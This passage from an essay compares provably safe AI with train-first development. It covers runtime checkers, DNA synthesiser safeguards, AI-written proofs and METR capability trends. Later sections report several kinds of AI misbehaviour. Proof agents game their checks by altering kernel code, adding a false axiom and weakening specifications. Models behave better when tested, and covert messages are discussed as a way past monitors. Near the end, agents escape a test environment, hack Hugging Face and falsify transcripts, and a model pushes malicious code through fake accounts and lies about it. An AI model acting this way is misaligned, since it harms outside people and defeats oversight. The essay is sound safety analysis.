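| 0 | 40 | 38 | Yes |
| 10 | 50 | 41 | Yes |
| 30 | 70 | 42 | No |

After ten minutes the model's limit is 9 degrees too high, but the proof is still valid. After half an hour the limit is too loose to be useful, much as interval bounds on a neural network get looser with each layer. A new reading tightens it again. This answers part of Dickson's objection about missing data, because we need only a limit on the starting temperature, not the state of every cell in the battery.

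However, the limits have to be true. If a damaged cell can heat the battery by 10 degrees a minute, and the proof assumes a lower limit, the proof doesn't show that the battery is safe. Someone has to use physics or experiments to find out how fast the battery can heat up, because a proof assistant won't supply that information.

Human behaviour is harder to limit. Like Dalrymple and colleagues, Ammann would use *non-determinism*, which means checking every action a person might take without giving any of them a probability. A probabilistic model might give a pedestrian at the kerb a one in 10,000 chance of stepping out, while a non-deterministic model includes both possibilities and requires the car to be ready for either. But if the model also allows any oncoming driver to swerve at any moment, we can't prove that driving on an ordinary two-lane road is safe. Engineers then have to assume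 that other drivers mostly stay in their lanes, and the guarantee fails if they don't.

A specification can also give a range for a probability when the exact value is unknown. Suppose the chance that a sensor fails in a given hour is somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. A sound guarantee has to use the higher figure, which gives an almost 10 percent chance of failure over 100 hours, compared with about 1 percent for the lower figure. The uncertainty makes the guarantee weaker, but it is still true.

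### Guarantees that cover a few seconds

Dickson expects that we will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. Ammann replies that short periods can be enough if the system always has a safe way out. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) describe one way to arrange this in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*.

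Imagine a self-driving car travelling at 20 metres per second. It can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. Each second, an AI system proposes a command. A backup program extends it into a plan that ends with the car stopped, and a checker simulates the plan and accepts it only if the car is safe throughout.

Suppose a fallen tree is 70 metres ahead and the AI proposes to keep going at the same speed. The car would travel 20 metres in the next second and then need 40 to stop, for a total of 60, so the checker accepts the plan. One second later, the tree is 50 metres away. The AI makes the same proposal, which would again take 60 metres, so the checker rejects it. The car then brakes, as the plan it already accepted requires, and stops 10 metres from the tree.

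The checker checks only about five seconds ahead, but the car stays safe for as long as it runs because it starts with a safe plan and replaces that plan only with another safe one. Mehmood and colleagues prove this in general. Neither the AI nor the backup program has to be correct, so both can be neural networks. In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, two collided when neural networks flew the planes directly. With the checker, all of them stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

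This is probably the strongest reply to Dickson, because it gets a lasting guarantee from a short calculation and lets developers use a capable system that nobody understands. But it needs a correct checker, an accurate model of how the car moves and a state in which the system can safely remain. A car can usually stop at the side of the road, but a power grid can't shut down without hurting people, so its backup would have to keep it running more cautiously. A backup also can't recall an escaped virus or undo the effects of advice that someone has already followed.

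Ammann would also monitor the system while it runs. If the battery reaches 55 degrees after ten minutes and the model's limit was 50, the model must be wrong and the backup should take over. In a comment on Ammann's post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, one of the critics Ammann was answering, called monitoring an excellent idea but thought it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. His objection seems unfair to the method, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and monitoring tests that. But it is a reasonable complaint about the name "guaranteed safe", which suggests a less conditional guarantee.

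Monitoring also works only if problems can be detected early enough. In 85 percent of Prokop's incidents, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping. A simple timer can detect a computer that has stopped, but detecting a wrong answer usually requires some independent idea of the right one.

### A DNA synthesiser that must not make pathogens

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA from a sequence of letters that a user supplies. Medical researchers need these machines, but someone could also use one to make a dangerous virus, so Tegmark and Omohundro want each machine to require a proof of safety.

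Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect people is to simulate years of interaction between the virus and a human body. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

David Manheim thought Dickson's critique was somewhat reasonable about Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims, but objected that it attacked a stronger claim than others had made. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". This requires a list of pathogens, not a simulated body, and Manheim is right that it is a much easier goal. But the same paper also describes an AI system that would check any sequence and reject those that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances,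 so Dickson was answering a claim the paper does make, though not the only one.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote both proposals, says he and Tegmark never meant a machine to work out which sequences are safe. In his version, a biosafety board approves a list of sequences and the synthesiser refuses to make anything else. The proof then only has to show that nobody, including a hostile AI, can make the synthesiser produce a sequence that isn't on the list.

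Ammann suggests a third approach, based on over-approximation. A virus has to get into human cells to infect someone, so we could model whether each protein in the virus could interact with each protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. If a virus has 20 proteins and human cells have 3,000 kinds of surface protein, this means 60,000 small calculations, each covering a patch of cell surface about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair of proteins lets the virus in, it can't infect anyone, so we don't need to predict the course of the disease.

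| What the machine would guarantee | What someone must know first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| It makes no pathogen on a list | Which sequences are too similar to a listed one | It can still make new pathogens |
| It makes only approved sequences | That each approved sequence is safe | Researchers have to wait for approval of anything new |
| It makes nothing that helps a virus enter human cells | How viral proteins interact with cell surfaces | It blocks some gene therapies |
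| It makes nothing harmful | How any sequence could affect health | Nobody knows this |

Ammann's approach is ingenious but leaves gaps. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a model of proteins alone would not be sound. A toxin can also kill without infecting anyone. The check blocks useful sequences too, and Ammann would allow some of them after developing antibodies against the risky proteins. Ammann admits that the whole scheme is too hard for current capabilities.

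The approved list requires the least new knowledge of biology, but it could badly slow research. There are about 10¹⁸⁰ possible sequences of 300 letters, and researchers often want ones that nobody has made before. The board would also have to judge each new sequence using the same incomplete knowledge of biology.

Probabilistic guarantees are not much help against people who are trying to cause the failure. Ammann points out that a proved limit on the chance of failure can be useful even if it isn't zero. That is true of a battery, but Dickson notes that a 1 percent chance of producing a pathogen is unacceptable when people are trying to produce one. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

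The buyer still has to know that the machine matches its proof. Ammann would connect the two with cryptography. For example, a chip could use a secret key to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running, and the buyer could compare that fingerprint with the one in the proof. This would also work for a chatbot on a distant server. The buyer would then have to trust the chip, as Ammann agrees, and the chip could be faulty or counterfeit. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that erases its keys if it detects tampering. That could reduce the need for continuous inspection, but someone would still have to check how the factory makes the chips.

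### Language, psychology and the work that remains

Ammann says the approach suits areas that scientists understand well and that chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate, such as power grids, supply chains and some research processes. But Ammann concedes that it is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. It is also a poor fit where the outcome depends on what particular people do, unless their differences average out.

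Electricity demand shows how averaging can help. If each of a million households has a 1 percent chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute, about 10,000 of them will do so, and the total will rarely be off by more than 300. Grid operators can plan for that total without knowing which households will boil a kettle. But the calculation assumes that households act independently, so it fails if half of them are watching the same football match and put the kettle on at half-time.

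Averaging doesn't help if an AI system manipulates one operator. Critics worry that a very capable system could hide messages or harmful effects in answers that pass every check. Ammann proposes accepting an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 answers would pass, its choice among them could convey ten bits.

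One commenter took this to imply a formal model of human psychology in which people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits. Nobody knows that number, and the AI could convey extra information by varying how long it takes to reply. Most valuable work, such as a report or an engineering design, also has many acceptable answers, unlike a sum.

Another commenter therefore asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if AI could do only tasks with provably correct and unique answers. Ammann gives no figure, but says developers could limit the number of acceptable answers rather than require only one, and argues that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of work. That range is crucial to whether AI built from theory can keep pace, because a power-grid controller with guarantees might compete well with one without them but would not replace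 a general-purpose assistant. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but powerful AI in general when arguing that they are necessary.

He also called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter considered this unfair, since the main proposal was less than a year old and funded projects were already testing it. Ammann's own example of a useful approximation comes from Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation that modeled the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulation worked well enough for the robot to play people, but it had no proven limit on its error, and missing a ball does no harm. ARIA later dropped its funding round for AI in physical systems, which removed one likely source of a more convincing test.

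### Missing labour and missing science

Part of the gap comes from a shortage of labour. Engineers already know a great deal about batteries, power lines and braking cars, but few people have the time and skill to turn this knowledge into formal models. Prokop's incidents suggest that more effort would help with specifications too. Of the 22 cases in which code was missing, Prokop judged that nine involved something the engineers could not reasonably have discovered in advance, and that someone could have thought of the situation in the other 13. These judgements are subjective, but they suggest that an assistant who kept asking "what if?" would have been valuable. Ammann wants AI to do this by generating surprising cases that a specification allows.

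More labour of this kind won't reveal which new proteins are dangerous or how a conversation will change someone's mind, because nobody can formalise knowledge that doesn't exist yet. Dickson notes that experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biological modelling and brain mapping without coming close to what the broadest guarantees require. AI may speed up this research, but much of it depends on experiments with living things, which take time.

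People also disagree about what counts as harm, and no experiment can settle whether an accurate but misleading photograph should count. They would have to choose a definition before anyone could prove that a chatbot avoids harm.

Specifying safety for a power grid mostly requires labour rather than new science, because engineers know the physics and can list the states to avoid. Limits on a DNA synthesiser require labour if they rely on a list of known threats, but new science if they must cover every threat. A general-purpose assistant requires new science and an agreed definition of harm. The claim that specification is at least as hard for AI as for ordinary software is therefore strongest for general-purpose assistants, which are the systems that leading developers sell.

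## Whether AI-written proofs remove the cost

Verified software was expensive mainly because proofs took so much skilled labour, and AI can now do much of that labour. In December 2025, Martin Kleppmann predicted that this would make formal verification mainstream. He calculated that the original seL4 proof took half a person-day per line of code, and guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. For most software, the bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. Kleppmann expected AI to make proofs far cheaper and increase demand for them, since a proof could replace human review of AI-written code. He suspected that the main obstacle would soon be culture rather than technology.

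If this is right, premise 3 may explain why verified software was rare in the past without telling us much about the future.

### Why nobody has to trust the prover

Language models make things up, but that doesn't matter for a proof once a proof assistant has checked it. Factoring is similar. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but if a stranger tells you they are 83 and 97, you can check with one multiplication, whether or not the stranger is honest.

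A prover can therefore fail on nearly every attempt and still be useful. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, 300 attempts will include at least one valid proof about 95 percent of the time, and the checker will reject the invalid ones. If we ask a model for 300 unproved programs instead, we have no equally reliable way to pick out a correct one.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent writes a proof, the checker returns the step that failed and what remains to be proved, and the agent tries again, up to 30 times. The system rejects proofs that use a command for accepting a claim without proving it. It proved every one of a set of expert-level theorems about how programs share memory.

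Errors can still get through if the checker has a bug, like the one Trail of Bits found in Lean, or if the theorem isn't the one people wanted.

### From short theorems to an operating system

seL4 is a natural test, because its developers have published tens of thousands of theorems with human-written proofs. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, trained a small language model to suggest the next step of a proof. Their system asks the model for 128 suggestions at a time, tries them in Isabelle, uses other tools to discard dead ends, and continues from the most promising results. It proved 77.6 percent of the theorems in the test, compared with 40.3 percent for Isabelle's standard automatic tool. A different model of the same size proved 52 percent of 660 theorems from parts of the proof that seL4's developers consider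 important.

He and colleagues' system succeeded mostly on theorems with short human proofs. The theorems it proved account for only 36.2 percent of the lines in the human proofs, and its success rate was around 20 percent when the human proof was longer than ten lines. The team also reports that the system would save 79.8 percent of experts' effort. That figure comes from a simulation in which the system finishes proofs that a person has started. The simulation gives a one-line proof the same weight as a hundred-line one. Theorems that needed no human help contribute 77.6 of the 79.8 points, so the share of lines is probably a better guide to the labour saved.

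He and colleagues also gave a three-step seL4 proof to two leading general-purpose models of late 2025, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Both failed, even after several rounds of error messages. Within months, similar models were writing proofs thousands of lines long when they could run the proof assistant themselves:

- Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, in *Proofs Promptly*, describe three experts who used AI agents to verify data structures, translate unverified code and move old proofs to new frameworks.
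- *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) is a researcher's account of having Claude prove one stage of a compiler correct.
- A presentation by the developers of Lean includes a proof about Move, a language for blockchain programs.
- Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes how AI translated a textbook's 1,276 formal statements and proved the translations correct.

| Project | What AI produced | Time with AI | Estimated time without AI |
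|---|---|---|---|
| *Proofs Promptly* | Thousands of lines of checked code | Two weeks for three experts | About half a year |
| Compiler stage | 7,800 lines of proof | About 96 hours | Several months |
| Move | 39,000 lines of proof | 27 working days | 5–6 months |
| *lf-lean* | 97 percent of the translations without help | About two person-days on the six hardest statements | 2.75 person-years |

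The estimates in the last column come from people who were pleased with the results, and some of the tasks were unusually suitable. The compiler proof, for example, adapted a technique that the researcher had already used for a similar stage. Even so, the researcher had to work out the reasoning a few times when Claude got stuck. If "half a year" means half a person-year, the work in the first and third projects fell by a factor of four or five. That is a big improvement, but writing a proof would still take more work than going without one.

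The strongest evidence is a proof of a whole operating system. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like system for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, slightly fewer than seL4's, and xv6's designers didn't plan for it to be verified. The work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, of which agents wrote nearly 1.3 million and tools generated the rest.

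The proof implies that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few permitted error messages. This requires the kernel to start up correctly, load the right program, keep other programs from interfering and recover its files after a power failure. The proof covers the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It also covers eight processor cores running at once, which the seL4 proofs still don't. During the work, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6, several of which could crash the kernel.

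Even if Kaashoek and Zeldovich worked on nothing else, the human effort was little more than half a person-year, compared with about 20 person-years for verifying seL4. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they could build on an existing logic for concurrent programs and an official model of the processor, and they haven't proved that programs can't leak information to each other. Their theorem also permits a system that never prints anything. But the reduction in effort is still much larger than a factor of five, on a task that experts would have considered extremely hard.

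AI has also reduced the work of keeping proofs up to date. Any change to xv6's source code can move instructions throughout the compiled kernel and break proofs everywhere. Agents repaired the proofs within several hours each time. Changing the specifications was slower because the team discovered problems one at a time, and each round took about an hour. A developer who knows exactly what to prove will therefore benefit much more than one who is still working it out.

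### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Mathematics provides an even larger example. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that in August 2026 Claude wrote out the theorem's proof in Lean in 11 days. A multi-year community project to do the same was already under way. Claude's proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Lean's main mathematical library.

Dozens of agents worked in parallel. At first they lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively, but they succeeded after switching to a platform with a shared map of which theorems were proved and what each remaining one depended on. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early. On the fifth morning, the agents allowed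 one to three weeks in their plan for the rest of one major part, and they finished it that evening.

People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Two independent checkers accepted the proof. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it can't depend on the shortcut behind Trail of Bits' false proof of the same theorem. In September, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) wrote that the achievement had "hardly caused a stir".

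This shows that AI can both fill in small steps and organise an enormous proof. However, Claude had a published human proof to follow, and mathematicians have agreed for centuries about what Fermat's Last Theorem means. A developer who wants to prove an AI system safe has no existing proof to follow and no agreed definition of safety.

### The bill moves from salaries to computing

Proofs that take little human time can still cost a lot of money. The Fermat proof used about six billion output tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million, those tokens would cost $60,000, not counting input tokens.

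*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 theorems with a commercial model, at an average of $12.60 each, would cost roughly $0.9 million to $1.8 million. The 11 person-years of work on the original proof come to about $1.5 million at the labour rate behind Klein and colleagues' cost estimate. seL4's proofs have since grown about fivefold, so the two figures may not cover the same theorems. AI could therefore still be much cheaper, though not close to free.

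AI-written proofs are quickly getting cheaper. *ProofCoder* (2026) raised the success rate on software proofs from 47 to 60 percent while cutting the cost of running the model by about half. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026), a paper on AI-designed database systems, reports that such proofs are fairly easy to obtain with GPT-6 Astra but still expensive. The system's prover uses substantially more tokens than the AI that writes the code. To save tokens, the system first searches for inputs that break the program and attempts a proof only if it finds none.

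The important comparison for keeping pace is between writing a program with a proof and writing the same program without one. Arnaud Spiwack, who has a doctorate in the field, tested this by writing specifications for a small logic-puzzle solver and leaving nearly all the code and proofs to an AI agent. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) reports that this was considerably faster than writing the program and its proof by hand, but probably slower than writing only the program. Spiwack guesses that the proofs cost about 100 times as much to generate as the code, and often used up a week's allowance of tokens in under two days.

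That ratio is worse than seL4's, where proof took about ten times as much work as programming, even counting the reusable tools. But 100 times a very small amount of work may still be practical. This was also one small project, and others have had a better experience. According to the Lean presentation, an engineer working on Microsoft's main cryptographic library said, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Cryptographic code has unusually clear specifications, so we expect proofs to be most competitive there.

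### When a proof speeds up the search

So far we have treated proof as extra work. Adam Chlipala, one of the creators of Fiat Cryptography, argues in Structure and Guarantees that proof can also help people find better programs. His main example is CryptOpt, which searches for faster versions of cryptographic code.

CryptOpt starts with a correct program and makes small random changes, such as swapping the order of two instructions. It runs each version on a real processor and keeps the fastest. A separate checker then proves that this version computes the same function as the original. People proved the checker correct, so nobody has to trust the search. Some of the resulting programs set speed records for particular algorithms on particular processors.

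The checker matters because a search for speed alone would favour incorrect programs, and the fastest might just return zero immediately. Tests would catch that program but could miss one that is wrong on one input in a trillion. As at AWS, a proof lets developers accept faster code that would otherwise be too risky.

Chlipala compares this with evolution. Under natural selection, testing an animal's fitness may take its whole lifetime, and even then the animal has met only some of the possible dangers. A checker can evaluate a design almost at once, for every situation its specification covers. Chlipala suggests that a language model, rather than a random process, could propose the changes, and hopes that people will eventually search for better AI agents this way.

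The argument is convincing for CryptOpt, where the slow program completely specifies the fast one. The designers also built the search and the checker together so that correct programs should never fail the check. An AI agent has no slow but safe version to compare it with, and Chlipala acknowledges that specifying safety for powerful agents looks very challenging.

Developers who train AI first and study it afterward also get some of the benefit. Anthropic finds that writing Lean seems to help Claude prove new results, because Claude can use partial proofs to test its ideas. If verification adds capability, developers will use it to make trained systems more capable as well as safer.

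### What people still have to do

Kleppmann expected the difficulty to move from proofs to specifications, and the 2026 projects mostly confirm this. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) found that AI could handle routine steps, but people still had to write the specifications, choose the mathematical concepts, and find the loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a program repeats a block of code. Their evidence is limited because they report only two completed theorems in detail, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich had similar trouble with much stronger agents and a much larger project.

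When the xv6 agents reached the file system, they tried to specify everything in terms of the raw bytes on the disk. The specifications became so long and fragile that the agents couldn't finish. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them use concepts such as files and directories, and the agents then completed the proofs. Several times, agents spent days adding lemmas without making progress, until the two researchers discarded the work and started again with clearer instructions. Their prompts were about three times as long as their paper.

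Agents also look for ways around a difficult proof. One xv6 agent had to prove that no other process could interfere with a newly created file. On one attempt it changed the kernel's code to make the proof easier. On another it added the missing claim as an axiom, which the checker accepts without proof. The claim was false because of a bug elsewhere in the kernel. The new axiom showed up in an automatic report of every axiom behind the main theorem. Spiwack's agent altered specifications, and once copied the entire program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct.

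The checker can't detect that an agent has weakened the theorem itself, so *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that reviewing and testing specifications has become more important than ever.

People don't have to review everything. The xv6 proof contains a specification for each function in the kernel, but these only have to fit together well enough to prove the final theorem, and if an agent's mistake prevents that, the proof fails. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could therefore concentrate their review on the final theorem and the model of the hardware.

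Even so, the two experts nearly missed a serious flaw in a proof about a system they knew extremely well. Toward the end, they asked an agent to confirm that all the work was finished, and learned from its reply that the proof about recovering from crashes was not. The theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it couldn't show that saved files would survive a crash. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. They then fixed the problem.

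### Does help with modelling come too late?

Dickson believes AI could model the world only once it was superintelligent, and by then guarantees might come too late to prevent a disaster. Ammann's approach relies on AI modelling the world earlier than that.

Dickson's claim now looks too pessimistic for machines that engineers already understand. The xv6 agents wrote about 4,500 lines that model a disk, an interrupt controller and other devices. The researchers ran small test programs on a real circuit board, an emulator and a simulated chip, then proved that their model of the computer allows the results they observed. Attempting proofs about the model also revealed a mistake in the processor's official description that could have let one core restore a memory setting another had just deleted. The agents were far from superintelligent, since they couldn't come up with the concept of a directory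 when they needed it.

But the hardware came with detailed manuals, and the researchers could test it as often as they liked. The 2026 results are much weaker evidence that AI can work out the missing science about biology and human behaviour in time. Dickson may therefore still be right about many of the worst threats.

### The prover is itself a trained system

All the long proofs described here depended on train-first models. The Fermat proof came from a general-purpose research model that Anthropic had not released. The xv6 team used Anthropic's most capable models for planning and cheaper ones for routine proofs. When Spiwack tried a cheaper model, the results were "disastrous".

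The checker means that we don't have to trust these models' proofs, but developers who want to build AI from theory still have to wait until train-first development produces a good enough prover. By then, a system about as capable as the prover already exists. They also depend on their competitors for access to the prover. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* calls this dependence "disconcerting", because companies can change the price, availability and abilities of their models unpredictably. A small model from He and colleagues is an alternative that anyone can run, but it struggles with proofs longer than ten lines.

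The same AI also makes ordinary programming faster. Suppose a program takes one year to write and nine more years to prove correct. The table shows how the gap changes when AI speeds up the two kinds of work by different amounts.

| | Program | Proof | Total, compared with the program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 12 months | 108 months | 10 times |
| AI makes both 10 times faster | 1.2 months | 10.8 months | 10 times |
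| AI makes programming 10 times faster and proof 100 times faster | 1.2 months | 1.1 months | 1.9 times |

In the second row, the proof delays release by almost 11 months instead of nine years. A bank or a railway might accept that, but it could still leave a leading AI developer a generation behind. The proof becomes competitive in the third row, where AI speeds up proof much more than programming. The xv6 result suggests that this is possible for some software, because proof was so much slower than programming to begin with and had more room to speed up. Spiwack's experience suggests that it isn't yet typical.

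Train-first developers also have the advantage of being able to use better AI right away. They can have coding agents run experiments and help train the next model without anyone first defining what a safe model is. Proof-writing agents need a theorem to prove, and nobody has written one that states what it means for a general-purpose AI system to be safe.

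## How fast train-first development moves and what it leaves unknown

Premise 5 is that competition gives developers no extra time. How much a delay hurts a developer depends on how far rivals get in the meantime, so we need a measure of how fast trained systems improve. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

### What a time horizon measures

METR judges a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 percent *time horizon* as the length, in human time, of tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

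METR pays professionals to do the tasks, has AI agents attempt the same ones, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's success from a task's length. Suppose the curve gives a model a 90 percent chance of success on one-hour tasks, 50 percent on eight-hour tasks and 10 percent on 64-hour tasks. The model's 50 percent horizon is then eight hours, and its 80 percent horizon, a stricter measure, is a little over two hours.

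The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

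The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

These estimates are rough. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the rest take. That month Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this forecast already seemed much too low. But the confidence interval for the March estimate ran from 5.3 to 66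 hours, and November's figure of 27 hours is fairly close to the original forecast, although it comes from different tasks.

### What a delay would cost

Suppose a developer can train a system in one year, and a safer method would take longer. The table shows how much rivals' horizons would grow during the extra time if they kept doubling at either rate.

| Length of the safer project | Extra time | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Growth at that rate | Growth if doubling takes seven months |
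|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent longer | 3.6 months | 1 | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| Twice as long | 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Ten times as long | 108 months | 30 | About a billion times | About 44,000 times |

This is not a forecast, because the trend will slow down or stop being meaningful long before the horizon grows a billion-fold. A 27-hour horizon multiplied by a billion would cover tasks that take a person more than three million years.

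Work also takes less calendar time when it is shared. Several people shared the work on the seL4 kernel, which took about ten times as much effort with its proof as without it, on the broadest count. AI agents can share work even more easily. The AI-written proof of the xv6 operating system took 102 days, slightly less time than one doubling takes. The delay for a program that someone can specify may therefore be closer to the table's top row than to its bottom row. We have no project length to put in the table for a general-purpose AI system, which nobody knows how to specify.

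Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 lasted about 0.4 of a doubling time, long enough for rivals' horizons to grow by about 30 percent. OpenAI's pauses earlier that year were shorter.

### Slower progress on work that is hard to check

METR's trend mainly covers tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score most of them. Developers can train models most easily on this kind of work because they can reward correct answers automatically.

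METR has begun to test work that requires more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. They rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

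This weakness affects both ways of building AI. A theory of safe AI requires finding the right concepts, which takes judgement, so AI may write excellent proofs for years before it can help much with the theory. Train-first developers need good evaluations to find out what they have made, and AI can't yet reliably design those either.

Models also seem to do much worse on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published for their internal research tasks. For the same models, the extrapolated 80 percent horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real work is messier and harder to score, and some of it may be impossible for anyone, which would make 80 percent success very hard to reach.

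Slower growth in horizons would change the table, but a constant gap would not, because a given delay spans the same number of doublings whether horizons start at ten minutes or ten hours. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If this continues, a safer method would have more time than METR's trend suggests, but a few months at one company is not much data.

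There is also evidence that progress is speeding up. METR examined how much AI helps research at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thinks AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

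Premise 5 therefore looks strong for delays of several years, which would leave a developer far behind at either doubling rate unless rivals had to wait too. It is much weaker for delays of a few months.

### What researchers can read inside a model

The case for training first depends on people being able to study the system afterward and fix what they find. Researchers have built several new tools for this since 2025.

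Each layer of a language model passes on a long list of numbers, called activations. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, translates them into concepts. It estimates how small changes in a layer's activations affect what the model writes next, and averages this over many positions in many texts. If we ask a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a lens like this might show the concept "Texas" in the middle layers, even though the model writes only "Austin".

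Some positions give very noisy estimates, which distort the average. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, although they present this as early work.

Researchers at Anthropic have also trained language models to answer questions about activations in plain English. This is much more convenient than reading lists of concepts, but the answers can be wrong, and no checker can confirm them the way a proof assistant confirms a proof.

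Such tools can help even if nobody understands the whole network. Models often recognise that they are in a test, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns that they can and do behave better as a result. Anthropic's researchers found activation patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognising a test. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more in some cases, so ordinary testing had made it look somewhat better than it was. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites this study in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as an influence on his own team's change of direction.

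Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from seeking full explanations of models partly because people may soon learn less from what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

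Investigators can't always use even these tools. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not question the main model involved. The investigators also found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. Henry concludes that no one read the model's internals, and that this doesn't show they were impossible to read.

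### A test that reached a real developer

The best-documented failure happened the same month, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. In each exercise, a model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

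XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious run. Claude Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target machine got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It looked there for related projects and chose one whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test.

Mythos 5 used the anonymity network Tor to get past GitHub's sign-up checks, submitted a change containing malicious code, and emailed the maintainer to ask for approval. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called it an "honest mistake", made the problem look fixed, and tried to add the code again. It also used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. It was still trying when it reached its token limit.

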